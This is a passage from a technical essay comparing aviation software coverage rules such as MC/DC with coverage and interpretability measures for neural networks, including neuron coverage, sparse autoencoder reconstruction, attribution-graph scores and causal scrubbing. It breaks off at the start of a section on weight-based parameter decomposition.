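A direct test of the aviation rules would compare programs developed to different levels and count the errors that remain. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) appears to do this. It reviews the British defence ministry's experience of static analysis, which means examining code without running it. German led a group at QinetiQ, a defence technology company, that gave the ministry independent advice on certifying aircraft. He wrote that analysts had found "no discernible difference" between code developed to level A of DO-178B and code developed to level B. Only level A requires MC/DC, so this would suggest that the extra testing achieved very little. He also reported "surprising amounts" of dead code at both levels, which the coverage rules should have exposed.

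The article gives no figures for the comparison because it breaks down the rate of anomalies (anything the analysts recorded as wrong) by programming language, not by software level. The rates range from 4 per thousand lines for programs in SPARK, the language designed for proof, to 500 for the worst program in C. German estimated that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

Much of the data came from the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft, according to Dewi Daniels, who helped analyse its software in the mid-1990s as a team leader at Lloyd's Register. The ministry had ordered an outside assessment because the aircraft contained so many safety-critical systems (Granville and Harrison, 1998). Daniels rejected German's conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Because of time pressure, the analysts had worked in parallel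 with the developers, and most of the code had not yet been through the verification that DO-178B requires.

Chapman, an engineer who had worked on the aircraft's mission computer, asked whether this was true of all the code or only the part Daniels had seen. Daniels replied that Lloyd's Register had analysed about half of it and another company had analysed the rest. He said some programs might have completed verification, but most had not.

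He had personally analysed the worst C program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. The engineer responsible for approving the software rejected it, and the manufacturer bought a replacement from another supplier. The anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

Daniels was writing from memory more than twenty years later, and he has spent his career in the industry the rules govern. German had not responded to Daniels's attempt to contact him, so there is no published answer to the objection. But Daniels knew the project first-hand, and his account explains the puzzling figure of one anomaly for every two lines, which would be extraordinary in software that had passed full verification.

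If he is right, the comparison is not evidence about MC/DC. The level A and level B programs had not yet received the testing that distinguishes the two levels, so there was no reason to expect a difference. That would also explain the dead code, since coverage analysis would not yet have exposed it.

Even a sound comparison of this kind would be hard to interpret, because different levels apply to different aircraft functions, often from different suppliers. Ellims (2019), replying to Daniels, made a similar point about the language figures, that nobody can tell whether SPARK produced better code or better programmers happened to use SPARK. Any real difference between the levels could also be small, since most decisions in avionics software have a single condition.

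A fair test would need similar programs that had completed verification at each level, and analysts who did not know each program's level. Analysts do some of this work already. In *Experience with static analysis*, a talk for the safety consultancy Adelard, Stroud (2026) described the issues that static analysis tools raise in software already certified to a high integrity level.

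## Neuron coverage: testing a network the way code is tested

The experiments on code coverage all used programs in which different inputs take different paths. The program that runs a neural network has almost no alternative paths. Its only decision that depends on the input is whether a unit's sum is below zero, and one line of code can make that decision for every unit. A single input normally produces both positive and negative sums, so one test can reach full statement and decision coverage. It also reaches full MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

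A neural network's code coverage would be just as high if someone replaced its trained weights with random numbers. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for every network, and for most networks one input was enough. They wanted a measure that depends on what a network has learned, so they measured coverage of its units instead of its lines of code.

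### Counting active units

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a set value, t:

neuron coverage = (number of units n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) ÷ N

T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the activation of unit n on input x, and N is the number of units. If a network has eight units and the only test image activates five of them, neuron coverage is 62.5%. An activated unit counts as covered even if nobody knows what it does, so neuron coverage measures how much of the network the tests exercised, not how much of it researchers can explain.

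Pei and colleagues set t at 0.75 and rescaled activations to between 0 and 1 where necessary. The ten inputs that ran all the code covered at most 33.1% of the units in any network. In the largest network, an image classifier with 94,059 units, they covered 0.3%.

The argument for neuron coverage is that each unit tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a unit that no test activates is like a learned rule that nobody has tested. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one unit for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car, and ordinary test pictures would probably not reveal this because few faces have red noses. The example is a good argument for unusual tests but a weak one for neuron coverage, because a red car and an ordinary face would activate both units without any test including a clown.

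Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all classify the same way. It picks one of the networks and alters the input step by step to increase this total:

(other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (activation of a unit that no test has yet activated)

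λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the new input to find this out. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

The tool finds errors by comparing networks, and it can do this without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without. The term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but it made the generated images differ from their starting images by 7% to 30% more. Pei and colleagues considered the tradeoff worthwhile, because a thousand nearly identical failures may have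 one cause. But an image's distance from its starting point is only indirect evidence that the failures have different causes.

Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. The tool achieved it on every network in less than four minutes, starting from 6 to 35 inputs. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, because some of their units were very hard to activate. A coverage threshold that a few dozen images can satisfy would be a weak test of a network that steers a car.

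### Finer measures of activation

Neuron coverage treats a unit as either active or inactive, although the size of its activation also affects the next layer. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed measures that take this size into account. The first step is to record each unit's lowest and highest activation on the training data. In the table, N is again the number of units.

| Measure | What the tests should do | Formula |
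|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of every unit's training range | Sections reached ÷ (k × N) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Take every unit both above and below its training range | (Units taken above + units taken below) ÷ (2 × N) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Take every unit above its training range | Units taken above ÷ N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Make every unit one of the k most active in its layer | Units that have been in the top k ÷ N |

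Suppose a unit's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and four tests produce activations of 0.5, 3.2, 3.7 and 12. If the training range is divided into ten equal sections, the tests reach two of them (0 to 1 and 3 to 4), so the unit's multisection coverage is 20%. Its strong activation coverage is 100% because the activation of 12 is above the training range. Its boundary coverage is only 50% because no test produces an activation below 0. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero, no test can, so a rule requiring 100% boundary coverage would need an exception, as MC/DC does for some avionics expressions.

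Multisection coverage measures how fully the tests span the range of the training data, while the boundary measures show whether the tests go beyond it. Ma and colleagues tried the measures on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The measures distinguished these from ordinary test images, and they took this as a sign that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects. That conclusion holds only if the measures respond to the errors themselves, not just to unusual inputs.

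### MC/DC between layers

None of these measures examines how one unit affects another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC to do this:

1. They treat each unit in one layer as a decision, and the units that feed it from the previous layer as its conditions.
2. A unit changes sign between two tests if its sum is below zero in one test and not in the other. In effect, the unit switches off or on.
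3. Two tests cover a pair of units if the condition unit changes sign, every other unit in its layer keeps its sign, and the decision unit changes sign.
4. Coverage is the number of covered pairs divided by the number of pairs in the network.

This is sign-sign coverage. In an example network, units A and B feed unit D. A's sum is the first input and B's sum is the second. D's sum is A + B − 1, and all three units replace negative sums with zero.

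| Test | Inputs | A | B | D's sum | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 2 | Off | 1 | On |
| 2 | −1, −1 | Off | Off | −1 | Off |
| 3 | −1, 2 | Off | 2 | 1 | On |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | On |
| 5 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Off |
| 6 | −0.1, 0.5 | Off | 0.5 | −0.5 | Off |

Test 4 switches on all three units, so it achieves full neuron coverage alone (with t = 0). Sign-sign coverage needs more tests. Tests 1 and 2 cover the pair A and D, because only A changes in the first layer and D changes with it. Tests 2 and 3 cover the pair B and D. Three tests therefore cover both conditions, the same number MC/DC would require for a two-condition decision in code.

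The resemblance to MC/DC is imperfect because a unit's activation varies in size, while a condition in code is only true or false. Between tests 4 and 5, D switches off although A and B stay on. This could not happen in code, where a decision changes only if one of its conditions does. Sun and colleagues therefore added three variants that count a large enough change in value instead of a change of sign, in the condition, the decision or both. The tester chooses how large the change must be. Sun and colleagues used a factor of two for one variant and five for another, and acknowledged choosing these values empirically.

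A more serious problem is that sign-sign coverage does not show that a condition unit can change the decision on its own. Tests 4 and 6 also cover the pair A and D, because A switches off, B stays on and D switches off. But B also falls from 2 to 0.5. If A alone had switched off, D's sum would have been 1 and D would have stayed on. Masking MC/DC also allows other conditions to change, but only if they cannot affect the outcome, and sign-sign coverage has no such restriction.

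The problem appears in Sun and colleagues' worked example. The decision unit's sum falls from 0.8 to −14, and the condition unit that switches off accounts for only 0.8 of the fall. The other 14 comes from a unit whose value rises from 0 to 2, which does not count as a sign change.

They tested the measures on ten small networks trained to read handwritten digits. On four of the networks, tests generated for the four variants reached 98.4% to 100% coverage, and 3.7% to 21.1% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. On a network for small colour photographs, sign-sign coverage was above 90%, and about 84% of the generated tests were adversarial examples.

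The number of pairs grows quickly with layer size, and two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units contain a million. Sun and colleagues found that they got comparable results when they counted only the pairs with the ten largest weights for each decision unit.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

On the digit networks, Sun and colleagues searched for a second input that changes the network's internal activity while staying as close as possible to the first. Such a search is likely to find adversarial examples whether or not coverage is a useful goal. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to such coverage measures in general in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They argued that adversarial examples are spread throughout the small regions that the measures define, while natural inputs are sparse, so earlier successes at finding faults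 probably came from the adversarial search and not from high coverage.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by varying only the pressure to increase coverage. The researchers took existing methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards varied activations. Tests with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, had less natural inputs and were more biased towards particular answers. In the digit experiment in *DeepXplore*, the coverage term also reduced the number of failures found.

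Other researchers have reached similar conclusions while proposing their own measures, which gives them a reason to find fault with existing ones. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage cannot show that a testing method is effective. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient. The disagreement resembles the one over code coverage and the number of tests, except that researchers also disagree about what to count in a network.

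*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice matters. It reports the coverage that standard test sets achieved on five networks, including LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, ResNet20, which classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

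| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | 60.2% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
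| MC/DC, sign-sign | 5.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| MC/DC, value-value | 100% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

The same 10,000 images cover from 0.9% to 100% of LeNet-1, depending on the measure. Changing the activation value t has a similar effect. LeNet-1 has higher coverage than LeNet-5 when t is 0 and much lower coverage when t is 0.75. Nothing in a network's design determines the right value of t, whereas a statement in a program has either run or not. A rule requiring 90% neuron coverage would therefore mean little unless it also fixed t, because developers could otherwise choose a value that let them pass.

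ResNet20 had full neuron coverage at t = 0 but misclassified 31% of the test images. In aviation, coverage counts towards approval only if the tests pass, and engineers correct the program when one fails. A network's developers usually accept some rate of wrong answers, so their coverage figure includes tests the network failed.

Usman and colleagues also point out that almost every test uses almost every unit, and that the network's behaviour changes because the activation values change. Activating a unit once may therefore reveal little. Their tool counts how many tests cover each item, so developers can see which parts of the network the tests have barely exercised.

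### Language models

Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, but language models are far larger and process text in sequence. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on BERT, T5 and Llama-2, three language models of different designs. Lei Ma, the first author of *DeepGauge*, worked on the study.

Ren and colleagues counted as units the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, the two main kinds of component in such a model, but left out the intermediate values that attention uses to compare words. They also averaged each unit's activation over all the words in a text, so a unit that responds strongly to a single word in a long passage could count as inactive.

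To test whether the measures respond to errors, they made two altered sets from 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. One set had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" misspelled as "Htow". The other had similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne". They compared how much each set added to the coverage of the original inputs.

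Both sets raised coverage by almost the same amount. In BERT-style models, the harmless changes raised strong activation coverage by 19.4 percentage points and the harmful ones by 20.1. Across all measures and model designs, the harmful changes added only about 0.3 percentage points more. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the measures seem to respond to errors, but far too weakly to help detect them. The result also weakens the early argument for the *DeepGauge* measures, since inputs can raise coverage just by being unusual.

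One of the newer measures tracks how units' activations vary together, and its value often fell when Ren and colleagues added tests. A modified version avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but its result depends on the order of the tests. Neither would be practical in a coverage rule, because a developer could lose compliance by adding tests under the first or gain it by reordering tests under the second.

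The measures were better indicators of input variety. In BERT, with t at 0.75, 2,500 inputs from one category gave 59.0% neuron coverage, 5,000 from the same category gave 67.5%, and 5,000 split between two categories gave 83.0%. Coverage rose in this order in 30 of 33 combinations of measure and model. Pei and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in a digit network, where two images of the same digit shared about 74 active units on average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits.

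Coverage also helped generate tests. Ren and colleagues altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words to make 10,000 new inputs. They then repeated the process but kept altering any input that increased coverage.

| Method | Inputs out of 10,000 that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
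| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Ren and colleagues call the improvement of 4.56 percentage points slight, though it means 29% more failures from the same number of inputs. Neuron coverage alone contributed almost nothing. The comparison with random changes is fair, and the result fits the Minnesota experiments on code, where selecting random tests by coverage gave a small gain on some programs. Measuring all three took about four and a half minutes on the classification tasks and a little over two hours on the text-generation tasks.

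Llama-2, the largest model in the study, dates from 2023 and is much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The computation needed for the simpler measures grows in proportion to the number of units, but Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage because it took too much computation even for the models they studied. Their formula multiplies the number of pairs of tests by the square of the number of units. For 5,000 tests on the 94,059-unit image classifier from *DeepXplore*, this gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about seven years at a billion steps a second. Sign-sign coverage, the closest equivalent of aviation's strictest measure, is therefore impractical on models much smaller than today's unless developers count only some of the pairs.

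### What the measures can add to a safety argument

Rob Ashmore helped to write the paper that adapted MC/DC to networks, and he works at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. He and a colleague later considered how much such measures could support a safety argument. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a presentation that does not represent defence ministry policy, identified four things that make coverage work for ordinary software, and concluded that none of them applies to networks:

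- Software has a complete set of requirements. Developers use networks for open-ended problems, such as recognising objects, for which nobody can write requirements that are accurate, complete and verifiable.
- Engineers can break the requirements down until a programmer can write code from each one. For a network, they can do this only to some extent.
- A program's behaviour is closely linked to its structure. The link between a network's active units and its behaviour is indirect, and researchers do not understand it well.
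- Engineers can measure coverage efficiently. The specialised hardware that runs networks may not give access to individual activations.

They concluded that coverage measures cannot give as much confidence in networks as they give in ordinary software. The first three reasons are more fundamental than the fourth, which better tools might resolve.

Ashmore and Banks thought other techniques could meet part of the same need. Developers can test a network's resistance to adversarial examples, or build logical constraints into its training, to show that it does what it should. They can look for behaviour that nobody asked for by searching for backdoors, which are hidden responses an attacker has trained into a network, or by using tools that infer a network's properties automatically. These techniques examine behaviour more directly than neuron coverage does, but each covers only some kinds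 of failure.

They also saw several uses for coverage measures beyond coverage's role in aviation. Developers could use coverage to compare training data with independent test data, decide whether more data is worth collecting, or generate inputs to add to the training set. Some evidence supports these uses. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample when developers can label only a few inputs, which fits their results on variety. Pei and colleagues retrained three digit-recognition networks with 100 of their generated inputs and improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs, although the coverage term was only one part of their method.

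Later measurements seem to weaken two of the other suggestions. Ashmore and Banks proposed choosing the better covered of two networks that perform equally well, and Usman and colleagues made a similar suggestion. But whether LeNet-1 or LeNet-5 is better covered depends on t, so the choice could depend on a setting that has nothing to do with safety. Ashmore and Banks also proposed monitoring a network in use by comparing its activations with recorded patterns. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm when units go outside their training range, but Ren and colleagues found that harmless misspellings often cause this, so many of the alarms might be false.

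Usman and colleagues suggest using coverage to find units that no test activates and removing them to shrink the network. This resembles deleting dead code, but without first finding out why the tests missed it. Such a unit might respond only to a rare emergency that the test set omits, and removing it would then make the network less safe while raising its neuron coverage.

Mats Heimdahl, a Minnesota researcher who had worked on generated tests for flight software, also studied neural networks. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note that measures based on a network's structure are burdensome because developers retrain networks repeatedly and must measure coverage again each time the weights change. They argue that testing gives more assurance when developers combine structural measures with ones that do not depend on the network's internals, much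 as aviation combines structural coverage with tests of every requirement.

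## How the explained share of a network is measured

To measure the explained share of a network, researchers need an explanation to test, which they don't need for measuring neuron coverage. In most of the measures, they replace the normal output of part of the network with the output their explanation predicts, then compare the result with the original. The measures differ in whether they compare internal activations or final predictions, and in the baseline they use for an explanation that explains nothing.

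### Variance unexplained

To rewrite a layer's activations on one token (a word or part of a word), a sparse autoencoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by the feature's strength and adds up the results. The total, x̂, is a reconstruction of the original activations, x. Researchers compare its error with that of a trivial reconstruction that always gives the average activations, x̄:

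fraction of variance unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences over all the units, and the explained share is one minus the fraction.

Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activations on four tokens are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average is 4, and the squared differences from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the autoencoder reconstructs these as 1, 3, 5 and 5, its only error is 2, on the last token, so the squared error is 4. It leaves 4 ÷ 20 = 20% of the variance unexplained and explains 80%. The 80% figure doesn't show that the whole error falls on one token, whereas a code coverage tool lists the lines that the tests missed.

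An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. To study the computation, researchers train a transcoder, which takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can help predict the output of that layer and every later one. The same formula applies, with x as the layer's true output, and researchers usually average the result over all layers.

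Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on two of Anthropic's models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model, in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026).

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Active features per token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
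| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

These figures can't be used to rank the explanations, because normalised error is not directly comparable between models with different input distributions (*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, 2025). The three transcoders also differ greatly in size.

The average hides large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer. A developer who reported only the last layer could claim to have explained 96% of the variance. Letting the transcoder distribute its active features among the layers reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and increased it in the last nine layers.

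Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens from training and evaluation if their activations were more than 20 times the average size at any layer. Nearly all of these were the first token of a text, so the exclusion may be harmless. But a coverage rule would have to specify which tokens a developer may leave out, just as the software standards must for untested code.

Larger transcoders explain more, but progress is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11% of its value. If the trend continued far beyond the fourfold range of sizes they tested, reducing unexplained variance from 27% to 10% would take about 500 times as many features, or some 600 million.

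### Loss recovered

Variance gives the same weight to every difference in activations, although some differences may have no effect on the model's predictions. Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers run the model three times on the same texts:

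1. They run it normally, which gives the original loss.
2. They set the chosen layer's activations to zero, which gives the ablated loss.
3. They replace those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which gives the explained loss.

loss recovered = (ablated loss − explained loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, describes measuring the loss recovered on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens held out from the autoencoder's training data. An autoencoder that always outputs zero recovers 0% of the loss, and a perfect one recovers 100%.

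Suppose the original loss is 2.00, the ablated loss is 7.00 and the explained loss is 2.25. The autoencoder recovers (7.00 − 2.25) ÷ (7.00 − 2.00) = 4.75 ÷ 5.00, or 95%.

Researchers could also remove a layer's information by replacing its activations with their average instead of zero, which usually disturbs the model less. If the loss with that baseline were 4.00, the same explanation would recover 1.75 ÷ 2.00, or 87.5%.

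| Baseline loss | Loss with the explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | 2.25 | 95% |
| 4.00 | 2.25 | 87.5% |
| 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 2.50 | 2.25 | 50% |

The explanation is equally good in every row because it always raises the loss by 0.25. This lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 13.5% to about 10.5%. The explanation would pass a 90% requirement with one baseline and fail it with the others, so a threshold means little unless it also specifies the baseline.

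The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the score. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations at a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought this score made the autoencoder look better than it was, because they had substituted its reconstruction into the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores highly.

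"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to setting those activations to zero. The paper prefers to measure how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. From the 98.2% alone, a reader would probably think the explanation nearly complete, but from the 10% alone, they would think it had lost most of what made GPT-4 good.

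The 10% isn't an explained share either, because loss falls slowly as computation increases, and a model trained with a tenth of the computation is much more than a tenth as good. The comparison needs no arbitrary ablation, but a developer can make it only if it has a series of similar models trained with different amounts of computation.

Most later work has kept the zero baseline, including *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. It treats the trade-off between reconstruction and the number of active features as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. Small gains in reconstruction don't reliably make the features more useful to a researcher.

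### Why one layer's score is not the model's score

When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with their reconstruction, every other layer still ran on its original weights, which nobody had explained. They could therefore score 98.2% without knowing anything about how the earlier layers produced those activations or what the later layers did with them. In software terms, they had checked the data at one connection between components, but not the components on either side.

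Scores from separate layers can't simply be combined. Suppose a model has 36 layers, and substituting any one layer's explanation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.25. If the increases added up, substituting all 36 would raise the loss to 11.00, which is worse than removing one layer completely in the earlier example. In practice, the errors can partly cancel, or they can grow because each explanation receives inputs that the previous ones have distorted, unlike the inputs it was trained on. Researchers can measure the combined effect only by substituting all the explanations at once.

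Ameisen and colleagues did this for the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model. With the largest transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, even though the transcoder's average reconstruction error was only 11.5%. They used prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many words that are easy to predict. The test covers only part of the model, because they left the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

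### Replacement and completeness scores

Because errors accumulate across layers, Ameisen and colleagues mostly analyse one prompt at a time and add an error node at each layer and token position. Each node holds the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output, so the corrected reconstruction reproduces the model's prediction on that prompt exactly. This exact match leaves open how much of the result depends on the corrections.

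They answer it with an attribution graph, a map of which parts influenced the prediction:

1. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the predicted token.
2. A connection between two nodes represents the direct effect of one on the other.
3. Researchers ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, and scale the effects so that those arriving at any node add up to 1. The matrix A holds the scaled effects.
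4. The matrix B = A + A² + A³ + … then gives the total influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length.

The replacement score is the share of the prediction's influence that comes from the prompt through features alone, without any contribution from error nodes:

replacement = sum of B(prediction, e) over all the prompt's tokens e

The completeness score looks at each node separately. If f(v) is the share of node v's input that does not come from error nodes, then

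completeness = sum of B(prediction, v) × f(v) ÷ sum of B(prediction, v)

The sums cover the features and the prediction itself, which has a weight of 1.

In a simple example, one token activates feature 1, feature 1 activates feature 2, and feature 2 produces the prediction. Each node after the token receives 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 90%, because 90% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, because it counts only influence that passes through every step without error. With ten steps, completeness would still be 90%, but replacement would fall to about 35%.

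Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged them over 100 prompts. They chose prompts on which the model correctly predicted an uncommon token that had not appeared earlier in the text. The table compares three ways of limiting the number of active features.

| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
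| Training penalty for each active feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Fixed number across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The same transcoder can be reported as 62%, 73% or 90% explained, depending on the formula. The worst method also depends on the measure. The training penalty leaves the most variance unexplained but has a higher replacement score than fixing the number of active features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the penalty's larger number of active features.

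Scores tend to be higher on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained. This does not show that explanations get worse as models grow, because the transcoders and prompts also differ. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error.

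A researcher can also raise the replacement score by choosing an explanation with shorter paths. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for transcoders trained separately for each layer, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ partly because cross-layer features can bypass steps. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders produced seven Copenhagen features that activated one another in sequence, while the cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model uses several steps. Programmers can similarly change an MC/DC figure by splitting a long expression into short ones.

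Neither score covers how the model determines which tokens to attend to, because the graph takes the attention patterns that occurred on the prompt as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer, B, to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph could therefore have a replacement score of 100% and still omit the most important step.

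The scores above are for complete graphs, which are usually too large to read. Researchers remove the less influential nodes, which then count as unexplained. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55, their default level of detail, and completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. At 27 nodes it was 0.58. A developer could therefore report one share for what the features capture and a lower one for what a person has examined.

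### Resampling what an explanation treats as irrelevant

Causal scrubbing tests a specific claim about how a network does something. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe the method. A sentence from Ameisen and colleagues shows the kind of behaviour it can test: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A language model will predict "Sally". Suppose a researcher thinks that one component of the model recalls the name that followed "Aunt" earlier, and that nothing else matters. The test works as follows:

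1. Replace the component's activation with its activation on a different text in which "Aunt" was also followed by "Sally". If the researcher is right, this should make no difference.
2. Replace the activations of the supposedly irrelevant parts with their activations on texts chosen at random.
3. Repeat this over many texts and measure the loss.

If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change. If it rises, the replaced activations carried information that the explanation left out.

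Chan and colleagues express the result as a percentage of loss recovered, but with a different baseline from the one for autoencoders. They shuffle the correct answers so that they no longer correspond to the model's outputs, and use the loss on the shuffled answers:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

In an appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the Redwood researchers warn that this percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction". For example, their explanation of a small model that judges whether a sequence of brackets balances recovered 72% of the loss. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, but a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion, would have had a loss of 0.57. The model is very confident, so wrong answers add a lot to its loss, and shuffling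 the answers gives a very high baseline. The explanation captured something real about the model, but 72% is a misleading summary of how well it predicted the answers.

The researchers prefer random activations to zeros or averages because zeros and averages can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose a model normally relies on components 1 and 2, and has learned to use component 3 as a backup if component 2 outputs zero. Setting component 2 to zero triggers the backup, so the loss hardly changes. Replacing its output with an activation from another text doesn't trigger the backup, so the model uses the wrong information and the loss rises.

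Like MC/DC, causal scrubbing tests a claim about which inputs affect an outcome by changing the others. But it measures average loss, so errors on individual texts can go unnoticed. If a network sometimes confuses two concepts, the scrubbed version may make the same number of such mistakes on different texts and get the same score. Average loss is therefore a poor measure of rare failures, which matter most in safety-critical systems.

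### Measures based on the weights

All the measures so far depend on activations, and so on the texts that researchers choose. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Researchers write the network's weights, W, as a sum of simpler parts:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

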